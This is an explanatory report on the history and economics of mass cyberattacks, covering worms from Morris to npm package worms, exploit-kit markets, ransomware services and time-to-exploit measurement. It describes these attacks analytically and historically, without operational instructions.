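Attack traffic sometimes begins before a flaw is disclosed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that GreyNoise saw exploitation of a VMware flaw 36 days before disclosure and of a MikroTik flaw 24 days before. Attacks on a Cisco flaw came in five surges in the 18 days before disclosure. In such cases attackers already have an exploit, and scanning lets them use it widely before owners know about the flaw.

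### React2Shell, day by day

React2Shell, a flaw in the popular website-building toolkit React, shows the more usual sequence. Lachlan Davidson reported it to React's maintainers at Meta on 29 November 2025. The maintainers published it with a patch on 3 December. Other people soon released working exploits and automated scanners.

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, tracked the attacks from two small network telescopes in India. The first attempt arrived early on 5 December, from an address in the Netherlands. About five minutes later the same machine reached the second telescope, and over the month it tried all 635 addresses across both telescopes. Only one other source appeared on the first day. Traffic at the larger telescope peaked on 19 December at 88,197 connections, and by the end of the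 month 735 sources had taken part. With so few addresses, the telescopes could easily have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

Mass exploitation of a new flaw doesn't require many attackers. At the larger telescope, half of the sources contacted 32 or fewer of its 511 addresses, and only a small number contacted them all. GreyNoise also found the activity concentrated, with 44.5% of its 5.93 million React2Shell sessions coming from one provider.

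### A step change in finding targets

Scanning has clearly undergone a step change, since the volume of probing rose and stayed high, but the evidence for one in exploitation is much weaker. The first attack on Heartbleed came within a day in 2014, and the first on React2Shell within about two days in 2025. Singh and colleagues cite studies that found attacks within hours on Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a common logging component. Three cases measured with different instruments don't establish a trend, but they suggest that the delay before attacks was already short soon after ZMap appeared.

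Before ZMap, attackers could already scan the internet with botnets and worms. ZMap and its main rival, Masscan, made a bigger difference to researchers, who had no hijacked computers to use. Even in January 2014, most scans that covered at least a tenth of the internet used neither tool.

Griffioen and colleagues report that surges of scanning after a disclosure usually fade within weeks. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026), however, reports that new sources kept appearing at a roughly steady rate long after disclosure. These findings are compatible, because a flaw can lose most of its traffic and still attract new sources.

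Scanning alone therefore looks like preparation for a step change, since it doesn't reduce the cost of an exploit. But once attackers can cheaply list vulnerable machines, any fall in the cost of exploits matters more, because they can use each new exploit against nearly every exposed machine before most owners have patched.

Scanning also helps keep old exploits in use, since looking for the last unpatched machines takes almost no effort. In data from the second half of 2025, GreyNoise (2026) counted 7.3 million sessions aimed at flaws from before 2015, four times as many as for flaws from 2023 and 2024 combined. One flaw from 1999 accounted for most of them, but attackers were also still trying Shellshock, disclosed in 2014.

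## Worms and attacks that spread without an operator

An attacker who has a list of vulnerable machines still has to attack them. A worm automates this step by making each infected machine find and infect others, without further help from the worm's author or a click from the victim. The victims supply the computers and bandwidth, so each additional target costs the author almost nothing, and an attack can be profitable even if each victim yields only a few cents. But once the worm is released, its author has little control over which machines it infects or when it stops.

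### Morris, Code Red and Slammer

In 1982 two researchers at Xerox wrote harmless worms that did chores such as posting announcements on office computers. According to *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, the research ended because a malfunction could have dire consequences. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a short program whose hidden copies used up the computing power of machines across the United States. It took six and a half hours for someone at Harvard to post a warning. The worm infected several thousand machines, according to *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. The internet was small then, and Donelan (2001), in a message to a mailing list for network operators titled *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, estimates that the worm infected 10% of all hosts.

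Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Its first version spread slowly, but a revised one infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July, peaking at over 2,000 a minute. The number of active infections rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, when people switched off their computers. Dedicated web servers run all night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many victims were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The worm also crashed or restarted routers and printers that it couldn't infect.

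One estimate put the cost of Code Red and its successors above $2.6 billion, or more than $7,000 for each machine infected on 19 July. That seems high for an infection that a restart removed, although a later worm that used the same flaw left a back door. Donelan doubted the impact at the time, asking for hard data and wondering whether a recent train accident in Baltimore had disrupted the internet more.

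On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft database software, reaching more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic cut off many sites. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and interference with elections among the results. Most of the people affected had never run the software. Many networks began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but was far too late to prevent infections.

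### The growth curve

Epidemiologists have long used a simple equation for infections that spread by random contact, and it also fits worms that try addresses at random. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, then

*di*/*dt* = *βi*(1 − *i*)

Here *β* is the rate at which one infected machine infects others at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean. The factor 1 − *i* slows the growth as clean machines run out. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

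*i*(*t*) = *e*^(*β*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + *e*^(*β*(*t* − *T*)))

*T* is when half the vulnerable machines are infected. For Code Red, a curve with 360,000 machines, a *β* of 1.6 per hour and a *T* of 16:00 on 19 July matches the measurements reasonably well. For Slammer, *β* was about 7 per minute.

The Slammer study gives doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red. At those rates, Slammer would need about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes, to grow from one machine to 75,000. Code Red would need 18.5 doublings, or over 11 hours, to reach 359,000.

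Both published doubling times seem slightly too long. They equal 1/*β*, the average time an infected machine takes to infect one more. Since each new victim starts infecting others at once, the number of infected machines doubles sooner, after 0.69/*β*. That gives about 5.9 seconds for Slammer and 26 minutes for Code Red, and cuts the total times to 1.6 minutes and 8 hours. The shorter times fit the record better, since Code Red's fast version appeared at about 10:00 and, by the fitted curve, had infected half its eventual victims by 16:00. Slammer was about 260 times as fast as Code Red on either calculation.

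Slammer took ten minutes rather than two to reach most of its victims. The logistic curve explains part of the delay, because late in an outbreak most attempts reach machines that are already infected or were never vulnerable. But Slammer's growth fell below even the logistic curve. After about three minutes its copies were sending 55 million probes a second and competing with one another for bandwidth, and some networks failed under the load. Code Red slowed partly because owners disconnected or repaired some machines during the day, and because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight.

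The curve describes an average outbreak, but luck in the first few infections can change the outcome a lot. In 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but 80% or more in the worst few outbreaks. Moore and colleagues therefore warned against designing defences for the average case.

For a worm that tries addresses at random, *β* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If owners had patched half of the machines vulnerable to Code Red before it arrived, the number of infections would have taken twice as long to double. Each owner who installs a patch therefore also gives some protection to those who haven't.

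### Conficker and Mirai

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, spread through a flaw in Windows. Estimates of how many machines it infected ranged from several million to more than ten million. Such counts are uncertain because one computer can appear under many IP addresses. During two weeks of August 2001, for example, researchers saw two million addresses spreading the Code Red worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

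Conficker disrupted some hospitals and military networks in Europe, but its operators did surprisingly little with it. A group of companies and researchers blocked many of the internet addresses the worm could have used to receive commands. They couldn't clean the infected machines, many of which were probably still scanning in 2014.

In 2016, Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers instead of PCs. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked it for seven months using a network telescope and other records. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices then hovered between 200,000 and 300,000, and peaked at about 600,000 in late November after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in routers.

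At first, Mirai spread by logging in to devices with default passwords that their owners had never changed, without exploiting any programming error. It spread without an operator, but people directed the infected devices to flood chosen targets with traffic. One flood, against the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, exceeded 600 gigabits per second.

The cameras' owners had little reason to notice, because the harm fell on others. The most visible case was in October 2016, when an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made many popular sites unreachable for people who had no dealings with Dyn or the cameras. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks, many of them on game servers, but give no total for the losses.

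Mirai's author published its source code in September 2016, and competing groups were soon running their own versions. The number of infected devices still fell to roughly 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The largest drop was at Telefónica Colombia, where infections fell by 98.5%. The researchers took this as a sign that some network operators had acted, since few owners would have fixed their own devices.

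### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017 harmed people beyond the owners of infected computers, most visibly in Britain, where the National Health Service (NHS), by its own estimate, cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Many of those patients were probably affected even though their own computers at home were well patched.

A month later, NotPetya did more damage than WannaCry with fewer infections. It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and then spread within their networks, partly through the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used and partly with passwords taken from infected machines. The US government estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, well above the roughly $4 billion lost to WannaCry. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and trucks queued outside ports it operated because the gates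 couldn't process their containers. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and said its main target was Ukraine. If so, much of the $10 billion in damage was collateral. A worm that enters a multinational company through its Kyiv office can spread to its offices in other countries, so an attacker with a specific target may be unable to confine the harm to that target.

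### Patches that owners had not installed

Microsoft released a patch 23 days before the fast version of Code Red, about six months before Slammer, four weeks before Conficker, 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Morris and the original Mirai are exceptions. Programmers wrote fixes for Morris while it was spreading, and Mirai's victims needed new passwords instead of a patch.

Code Red provides the best evidence on how slowly owners patched their machines. Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the machines infected on 19 July. News media had widely reported that the worm would resume on 1 August, yet in the last week of July the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. After the worm resumed, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. By mid-August it had reached 66% in Britain but only 13% in China, which suggests that warnings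 in English were less effective there. The second wave still infected about 275,000 machines in a day.

On 19 July, so many infected machines were scanning for new victims that the worm got into some computers while their owners were installing the patch.

Once a worm is spreading, patching is too slow to stop it. Most Code Red victims took 16 days to remove the flaw. Moore and colleagues simulated blocking the worm's traffic inside the network instead, and found that a successful system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths, which no system could do in 2003. Owners could have avoided most of these infections only by installing patches beforehand. Even that would only have partly protected them against NotPetya, which could also use stolen passwords to get into patched machines.

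### Why network worms became rarer

After Conficker, more than eight years passed before another Windows worm caused comparable alarm. Four explanations for this gap are common, but none fully fits the events of 2017.

The Blaster worm spread in 2003 with a reported doubling time of nine minutes, and Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default the next year. A firewall refuses unsolicited connections, so a worm can't reach a vulnerable service behind it. This protects a home computer well. Inside a company, however, machines have to accept connections from one another to share files and printers, so firewalls did little to stop a worm that had already got in. WannaCry and NotPetya did much of their damage inside company networks.

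Automatic updates shorten the time in which a worm can exploit a published flaw. They don't help organisations that switch them off to test patches first, or that run equipment which can't be updated. The NHS had both problems in 2017. NotPetya complicates this explanation, because its first victims were infected through a software update.

Address translation had a similar effect to firewalls. A home router lets several devices share one public address, so a worm that tries addresses at random reaches the router, not the laptop behind it. Mirai got around this by infecting routers, along with cameras that owners had made reachable from outside. In 2017, address translation did not protect companies that already had an infected machine on their internal network.

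Criminals' preference for quiet profit is the explanation that best fits the 2017 outbreaks. A worm that infects hundreds of thousands of machines in a day draws attention from security companies and police around the world, while a gang that breaks into a few firms unnoticed can choose its victims and negotiate. WannaCry earned very little, but investigators blamed both outbreaks on states, which can afford to lose money on an attack. Criminals' preference for profit doesn't help predict what states will do, however, and it offers little protection from someone who wants disruption for its own sake.

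These changes overlapped in time, and nobody has separated their effects. The technical changes removed many easy targets on the open internet, and the economic change reduced the number of people who wanted to attack what remained, but a large worm was still possible.

### Worms in software package registries

Since 2025 the most active worms have spread among software developers. Developers build most modern programs from packages, pieces of reusable code that they download from public registries. The largest registry is npm, which GitHub runs. If a worm infects the computer of someone who maintains a package, it can steal their publishing credentials and release infected versions of the package. Other developers then install those versions, and the worm can spread from their computers in the same way. The worm doesn't need an unpatched flaw, so an outbreak may not appear in counts of exploited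 vulnerabilities.

GitHub learned of the first big outbreak, Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) also counts over 500 packages, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), published the same day, counts over 180. According to the security site BeyondMachines, a second wave in November used more than 350 maintainers' accounts, compromised between 492 and 1,000 packages, and was discovered three days after it began.

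The next year's waves were faster. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious releases of one family of packages within six minutes, and the worm had reached 169 npm packages by the end of the day, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The worm's source code became public on 12 May, and copycats followed. Another wave that month involved over 600 packages, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. In June GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft code repositories to contain a worm called Miasma, according to Constantin's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026).

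ChainDrop, which began on 4 August 2026, had the widest potential reach. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 430 compromised packages, including some from the delivery company Deliveroo. Microsoft also put the number above 400. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a count of 1,381 versions of 868 packages, and Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* reports 2,225 affected versions. The counts differ partly because some are of versions instead of packages, and presumably also because they were made at different times.

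The two billion monthly installs measure popularity, not infections. An infected version of a package that developers install millions of times a month may have been available for only a few hours, and many projects stay on an older version until someone updates them. None of these counts shows how many computers ran the malicious code, so they can't be compared with the 75,000 machines Slammer infected.

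GitHub can contain this worm by deleting infected packages from npm, the central registry it depends on, an option that did not exist for Slammer. GitHub wrote that its response in September 2025, together with that of volunteer maintainers, had prevented a potentially endless stream of attacks. This is the company's judgement of its own work, though the outbreak did end. Finding infected packages is harder than deleting them. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages on npm each day, and GitHub has a person check each suspected one before removal, because even a 1% error rate would block hundreds of legitimate releases daily.

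GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (December 2025) announced another safeguard, staged publishing, which holds a new version until its owner approves it with a second proof of identity. GitHub introduced it as an option in May 2026. In June GitHub began freezing important accounts for 72 hours after certain changes, and in July its tool for updating packages began waiting three days before proposing a new release. A three-day wait would have been more than enough for ChainDrop, which security firms described within a day, but only just enough for the November 2025 wave.

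ChainDrop arrived after all of these changes and still compromised hundreds of packages. The attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and released the infected versions through the project's normal process, so the packages carried valid signatures of origin. The method was essentially the same as the year before. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026 the security firm Aikido found a known version of the worm in only four package releases. That may mean the defences had improved, or only that this attempt was a poor one.

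None of these outbreaks depended on AI to spread, though AI could plausibly help future worms cope with more varied systems.

### Which outbreaks were systemic

The table applies the three tests for a systemic threat to each outbreak. The second column of answers is about society as a whole, because some individual victims did not recover their data.

| Outbreak | Common cause? | Beyond the capacity to recover? | Harm to those not attacked? |
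| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris, 1988 | Yes, shared Unix software | No | Yes, disrupted communication |
| Code Red, 2001 | Yes, Microsoft's web server | No | Limited, mainly crashed devices |
| Slammer, 2003 | Yes, Microsoft's database software | No | Yes, air travellers and bank customers |
| Conficker, 2008 | Yes, Windows | No, though many machines stayed infected | Limited |
| Mirai, 2016 | Yes, default passwords | No | Yes, users of sites that relied on Dyn |
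| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes, Windows | No | Yes, hospital patients |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, one accounting program, then Windows networks | No, but close for Maersk | Yes, shipping customers |
| Package worms, 2025–26 | Yes, one registry and stolen credentials | No | Possible, but nobody has measured it |

Every worm passes the first test, because a worm can't spread far without a weakness that many machines share. Most also pass the third. The harm to outsiders depended more on what the infected machines did than on how many there were. For example, Slammer infected about a fifth as many machines as Code Red but disrupted far more lives.

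None clearly passed the second test, but the reasons aren't all reassuring. Restarting a machine removed Code Red or Slammer, and Slammer had no instructions to destroy anything. Moore and colleagues thought that a destructive version of Slammer, or one aimed at more popular software, would probably have done far more harm. NotPetya was destructive, but Maersk rebuilt thousands of computers in about ten days because suppliers and specialists were free to help. If several large shipping companies had needed the same help in the same week, the recovery would have taken longer, and their customers would have had fewer other ships to turn to.

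## Exploit kits and the market for ready-made attacks

Most criminals lack the programming skill to write a worm, but exploit kits let them rent attacks that others had written. A kit was a package of exploits for flaws in web browsers and their plug-ins, such as Adobe Flash and Java. When a browser loaded a page that led to the kit's server, the kit checked what software the visitor was running and tried a suitable exploit. If the exploit worked, the kit installed the malware the customer had chosen, without the visitor having to click on anything. Kits date back at least to MPack in 2006 and were a major danger to home computers for about ten years.

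### A division of labour

Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, called this market "exploit-as-a-service". One group wrote the kit and kept its exploits up to date. Customers rented it and supplied their own malware. Other people supplied the visitors, mostly by hacking ordinary websites to redirect their visitors to a kit. One trader in visitors paid $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand, regardless of quality. Customers who didn't want to handle the break-in themselves could pay a service to install their program on other people's computers.

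In the spring of 2012, the researchers collected about 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had found while scanning the web. They took more than 10,000 malicious programs from these addresses and a second list, ran them in a sealed environment and sorted them by behaviour. The programs belonged to at least 32 families, including password stealers and fake antivirus products. The Blackhole kit accounted for 29% of the malicious addresses and more than half of the sites that the researchers could link to a kit. Nearly half of the hacked sites led straight to a malicious program, with no sign of which kit, if any, was involved.

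Kit operators kept changing their web addresses, and the median address lasted 2.5 hours. Google directly flagged a minority of the addresses, and took a median of 17 hours to do so. Avoiding obscure websites didn't keep people safe either, because the busiest 1% of the hacked sites each drew about a quarter as many daily look-ups as google.com in the same data.

Attackers infected many machines to resell access to them. About 35% of visits to exploit kit pages went to pages that installed ZeroAccess, a "dropper" program that lets its operator install other criminals' malware for a fee.

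### What customers paid and sellers earned

The prices below come from Grier and colleagues, from KrebsOnSecurity, the site that Mirai later attacked, and, for Disdain, from the news site CyberScoop.

| Kit | Date | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | November 2009 | $400 for use on one web domain |
| Phoenix | By 2012 | From $2,200 |
| Blackhole, on the seller's server | 2012–13 | $50 an hour, $200 a week or $500 a month |
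| Blackhole, licence only | January 2013 | $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year |
| Cool | January 2013 | $10,000 a month |
| Disdain | 2017 | $80 a day or $1,400 a month |

Suppose a customer rents Blackhole for a month for $500 and buys 100,000 visits at $3 per thousand. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed that it infected 9–14% of visitors. At 10%, the customer gets 10,000 infected machines for $800, or 8 cents each. By Herley's figures, such machines sold for slightly more in developed countries, at 10 to 18 cents. A customer who had to spend $100,000 on exploits first would have paid more than $10 per machine. A seller with a thousand customers could recover the same $100,000 by charging each $100.

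Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month, according to Group-IB, a Russian security firm that helped the police find him. A thousand customers paying the full monthly price of $500 would have brought in ten times as much, so most of them can't have paid it every month. The Russian interior ministry estimated the gang's total earnings at about $2.3 million, KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported. Over roughly three years, that is a little over $60,000 a month, which is consistent with Group-IB's estimate.

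Customers could earn far more than the seller. In October 2015, Biasini, a researcher at Cisco's security group Talos, estimated that one operator using a later kit, Angler, was making more than $30 million a year from ransomware. That is about 50 times Paunch's reported income. The estimate extrapolates from one month of data on one of the operator's servers. Biasini's figure of $60 million for all Angler users is even less reliable because it also assumes that the other half of Angler's traffic was equally profitable.

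### Why old flaws were enough

Exploit kits contained little that was new. Kotov and Massacci, in *Anatomy of Exploit Kits: Preliminary Analysis of Exploit Kits as Software Artefacts*, examined the source code of more than 30 kits and found that they used very few vulnerabilities, and in a rather unsophisticated way. The kits' main strength was helping customers avoid detection, monitor their traffic and manage exploits.

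Even an unsophisticated exploit can be reliable. In *MalwareLab*, Allodi, Kotov and Massacci installed leaked kits in an isolated laboratory and attacked their own computers. In their first trial, each exploit either worked every time against the software it was meant for or never worked at all. Their second experiment tested ten kits against many plausible combinations of old and new software to see how quickly a kit went out of date. Sellers typically advertised that a kit would infect 15–25% of visitors, well above the rates in the Blackhole screenshots. A customer without technical skill had no easy way to check such a claim in advance.

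A 2011 analysis on Kaspersky's research site Securelist found that most of the flaws exploited by kits were old and already had patches, and that kits reused 41% of them. Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* (2017) explains why old flaws were enough. PCs commonly went weeks or months without updates, so a kit seller could wait for a patch to appear, add an exploit for the flaw and still infect many PCs. A zero-day would have reached more machines, but it cost much more. This fits the work-averse attacker model, in which attackers don't pay for a new exploit while the old one still earns enough.

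The Cool kit was an exception. Paunch rented it out alongside Blackhole at 20 times Blackhole's monthly price, and an associate announced a budget of $100,000 for unpublished browser exploits. Only two gangs are known to have used Cool. One of them spread ransomware, which could bring in enough to cover the rent. Symantec estimated that one ransomware group was taking close to $400,000 a month.

Expensive exploits didn't stay exclusive for long. The Cool kit included an exploit for a Windows flaw that researchers had first seen in Duqu, a worm probably related to the Stuxnet sabotage program. The exploit was probably a government secret at first. About a week after a French researcher drew attention to its use in Cool, it also appeared in Blackhole, which cost $500 a month.

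### Two waves of arrests

Russian police arrested Paunch and about a dozen others in October 2013. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported that a court later sentenced Paunch, whose real name is Dmitry Fedotov, to seven years in a penal colony. The number of kits fell in 2014, according to Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits*, but Angler soon replaced Blackhole.

Kaspersky Lab's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) traces the Angler exploit kit to Lurk, a gang that allegedly stole more than $45 million from Russian companies and banks. Lurk had built it for its own thefts and began renting it out in late 2013. Kaspersky suggests that better bank security had cut the gang's income while it still had staff and servers to pay for.

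Measurements of Angler's market share vary widely. The security firm Sophos saw it rise from under 23% of kit activity in September 2014 to over 82% in May 2015, according to Dark Reading's *Angler Climbing To Top Of Exploit Heap* (2015). Infoblox, which monitors domain names, put it at 30% in the third quarter of 2015 and 56% in the fourth, as Softpedia reported. Each firm sees a different part of the internet, but both ranked Angler first.

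In 2016, Russian police arrested 50 people in connection with Lurk. Angler disappeared within a week, according to Biasini, who expected another kit to replace it, as Angler had replaced Blackhole. Customers did move to two rival kits, Rig and Neutrino, which raised their prices, but the market as a whole didn't recover. Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017) reports that Trend Micro counted 27 million kit attacks in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016. In early 2017, Proofpoint was still seeing about a tenth as much activity as a year earlier.

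The timing doesn't clearly show that the arrests caused the collapse. Proofpoint reports that activity had already fallen 94% from its January peak by May, before news of the arrests. Security Affairs' *Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?* describes a similar drop between April and June, which would fit the timing of the arrests better. It also reports that another large kit, Nuclear, became inactive in early May, although one graph shows it still active later that month.

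Police removed the leading exploit kit in both 2013 and 2016. A stronger kit dominated within two years of the first removal, but none did after the second. The main difference was that far fewer browsers were open to attack by 2016. Unit 42's *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* (2017) notes that kits were largely ineffective against Chrome, which updates itself. By May 2017, Internet Explorer 11 and Edge, the two Microsoft browsers that kits mainly attacked, together had only 19% of the desktop market.

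Flash was also becoming a worse target. Proofpoint cites an estimate by the security firm Qualys that Flash flaws were patched about 40% faster in 2016 than before. Chrome began to block Flash by default. According to the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future, Flash accounted for eight of the ten flaws that criminals used most in 2015, and three of the ten in 2017. Most of the exploit kit business had disappeared by the time Adobe ended support for Flash in 2020.

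The arrests probably made the decline sudden, while automatic updates and safer browsers kept the business from recovering. Rig's later decline supports this. In spring 2017 two of its biggest customers stopped using it, and its activity halved each time. One of them had switched to fake virus warnings that told people to call a bogus support line. By 2018, Trend Micro found that many other criminals had also turned from exploits to deceiving people. Crime therefore did not fall as much as kit attacks did. Kits had raised the level of exploitation for about a decade, but the rise was reversible because software companies found a way to patch machines without waiting for their owners.

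### Ransomware services and access for sale

Angler's customers had included the gangs behind CryptXXX and TeslaCrypt, two of the most active ransomware programs of the time. Ransomware groups later applied the same division of labour to attacks on whole organisations. In a ransomware service, the developers provide the program that locks the victim's files and usually a payment website. Their customers, called affiliates, carry out the attacks and give the developers a share of the ransom. Some affiliates buy access to an organisation from an initial access broker, who has broken in or obtained a working password. Droppers provided similar access to home computers.

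An exploit kit infection mostly hurt the computer's owner or the owner's bank. Ransomware in a hospital or port can also harm people who depend on it, so the market for ready-made attacks is now more likely to meet the third test for a systemic threat, which is harm to those who were not attacked.

Ransomware groups also use newer flaws than the kits did. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws it linked to ransomware were first identified through zero-day attacks. In January 2026, about a third of the flaws still had no public or commercial exploit, so some attackers must have had private ones. These are percentages of flaws, not victims, and the first attacker may not have been a ransomware group, since a spy could have used the flaw earlier. They also exclude break-ins with stolen passwords, which require no flaw.

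Even so, the contrast with the kits makes economic sense, because a home computer was worth cents to an attacker, while a company may pay a large ransom. An attacker therefore needs far fewer victims to recover the cost of a private exploit. The affiliate still doesn't have to write the exploit, since the broker or the developers can supply it.

### The dispute over public exploit code

Researchers often publish working exploits, and testing frameworks such as Metasploit collect them in a form that is easy to run. A company can use these frameworks to check whether a patch has worked, or whether its alarms go off during an attack. Criminals can use the same tools to attack other people's machines.

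The best evidence that attackers benefit from other people's work comes from Dan Guido, head of the security firm Trail of Bits, who studied 18 exploits from the 20 leading kits. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports that none was truly original. Guido traced the crucial code in each to a researcher's publication, a security company's blog post or an earlier espionage attack. Kit sellers also benefited in 2015, when the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, leaked onto the internet. According to CyberScoop, the Flash zero-days in those files helped drive the kit market.

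Guido's results also support the other side. If kit sellers could copy exploits from espionage attacks, they would have lost only part of their supply had researchers published nothing. Attackers also ignore most of what researchers publish. Allodi and Massacci, in *A Preliminary Analysis of Vulnerability Scores for Attacks in Wild*, compared a large public exploit database with Symantec's records of real attacks and found that the database was an unreliable guide to which flaws attackers used.

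VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, but added only about 420 such flaws to its list of exploited ones that year. Even if it had tracked exploits for all 420, attackers were known to have used at most about 4% of the flaws with exploit code.

Publishing exploit code may still do harm, because a kit needed only a few good exploits and the 4% may include the most damaging flaws. Nobody has measured how many break-ins defenders prevented by testing with the same code, so the net effect is unknown. It probably depends a lot on how fast people patch. A published exploit was valuable to a kit seller when PCs went months without updates, but nearly worthless against a browser that had already updated itself. For the same reason, waiting a few weeks after a patch before publishing exploit code mainly protects owners who install the patch in that time.

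VulnCheck attributes much of the 2025 growth in exploit code to AI, but says some of this code is misleading or doesn't work. Broken exploits would have been useless to Blackhole's customers, who couldn't have repaired them. They paid for working code, regular updates and support, which let them attack on a large scale through flaws that experts had known about for months. AI could have a similar effect without finding any new kind of flaw, if it gave unskilled people reliable attacks that previously only experts could carry out.

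## How the time from disclosure to exploitation is measured

Exploit kits could make money from flaws that had been public for months. Security firms now often report that attackers need only days, or no time at all. These reports rely on a measure called time-to-exploit, the interval from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known exploitation:

*time-to-exploit* = date of first known exploitation − date of disclosure

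A flaw disclosed on 1 March and first attacked on 6 March has a time-to-exploit of five days. If the first attack came on 20 February, the figure is minus nine days. Published averages and medians for 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days, mostly because organisations use different dates and different sets of flaws.

### Six dates for one flaw

The dates below belong to an invented flaw, but the sequence is realistic.

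| Event | Date |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor announces the flaw | 1 March |
| The vendor releases a patch | 3 March |
| The first attack takes place | 5 March |
| The CVE record appears | 10 March |
| A researcher publishes exploit code | 12 March |
| CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue | 20 March |

Attackers exploited the flaw four days after the announcement and two days after the patch. Counting from the CVE record gives minus five days, which makes the flaw look like a zero-day. An analyst who has only the CVE record and the catalogue would report ten days.

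The date of the first attack is the hardest to establish, because investigators know only about attacks that somebody noticed. Many reports give only a month or a quarter. In its analysis of flaws from 2023, Google's incident response firm Mandiant assumed the latest plausible date in such cases, so the real attacks probably began earlier. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) uses the more careful term "time to known exploitation".

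The date exploit code is published is a poor substitute for the date of the first attack. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant found that among the 2023 flaws with public exploit code, about three quarters were first attacked after the code came out and a quarter before. The delay after publication also varies. Attackers exploited a flaw in a WordPress payments plugin the day after code appeared, but took almost three months to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network devices that was much harder to exploit. VulnCheck has found broken exploits written by AI, which may make publication dates even less reliable.

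### What earlier studies found

In 2000 Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh proposed a life-cycle model for vulnerabilities and applied it to three cases. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Frei and colleagues later studied 14,000 flaws published between 1996 and 2006 and found that 95% of exploits were available within a month of disclosure. That figure doesn't show how soon anyone used the exploits in an attack.

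Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that had not yet been disclosed, and found 18 such flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that the attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. A time-to-exploit of minus 312 days means that an attacker kept a flaw secret for a long time, but it doesn't measure how fast the attacker wrote the exploit. The figure would become more negative if investigators got better at finding old traces. It is also a poor guide to when most of the harm occurs, because attacks on these flaws multiplied after disclosure.

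In 2020, Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 CVEs, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. The median time until the code was published was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits appeared very late.

### Four current series

Mandiant's series is the most quoted. Its mean time-to-exploit was 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reports a mean of 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports minus 1 day for 2024, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates minus 7 days for 2025. Accounts of this work differ on the starting date. SoS-VO describes it as public disclosure, while Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking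 exploitation timelines* describes it as the release of a patch.

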